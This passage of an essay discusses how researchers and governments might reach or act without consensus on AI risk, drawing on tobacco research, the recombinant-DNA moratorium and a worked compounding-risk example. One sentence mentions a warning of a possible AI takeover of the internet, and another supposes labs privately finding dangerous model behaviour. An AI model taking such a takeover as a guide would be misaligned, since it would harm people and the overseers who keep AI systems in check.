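Both quantitative studies depend on published papers. AI companies keep much of their best evidence private, so a citation network can't include it and rivals can't check it. If every lab privately found the same dangerous behaviour, researchers might agree without outsiders knowing. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem.

Commercial stakes can keep a question open after the evidence is fairly good, or close it too soon. The search for a safer cigarette produced real research, but it also served an industry that wanted to keep selling cigarettes. Research on making AI safer may similarly reduce the danger, and it also helps companies argue that they can continue developing AI. A company with a product to launch may also be unable to wait for a dispute to end, whereas a systematist could spend ten years defending an evolutionary tree.

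AI also changes faster than scientific opinion usually does. The best-known paper on back-propagation appeared about seventeen years after *Perceptrons*, and modularity took about ten years to fall in the research on same-sex parents. In his September essay, Amodei warned of a possible takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months. By the time researchers agree about one generation of models, companies may have replaced it with one that behaves differently. AI could shorten the delay by helping to run experiments and check arguments, but the people in a dispute would still have to trust its work.

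The harm may also come before the factions agree. If each year of development carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, over five years and about 18% over twenty. Someone who puts the yearly risk at one in a million would reasonably see much less need to hurry, and might worry more about the medical discoveries lost to a delay. Because the factions disagree about the yearly risk, they also disagree about how long they can safely keep arguing.

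Governments have acted without complete agreement before. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out before the scientific literature had settled, by Shwed and Bearman's measure. Berg and his colleagues likewise asked for a moratorium when the danger was only a possibility. Both decisions could be revised as evidence arrived, and the NIH did relax its rules when experiments were reassuring. An AI rule could work the same way if it specified in advance which results would loosen or tighten it. Someone without a stake in the answer would also have to judge the results, and the factions would probably fight over who that should be.
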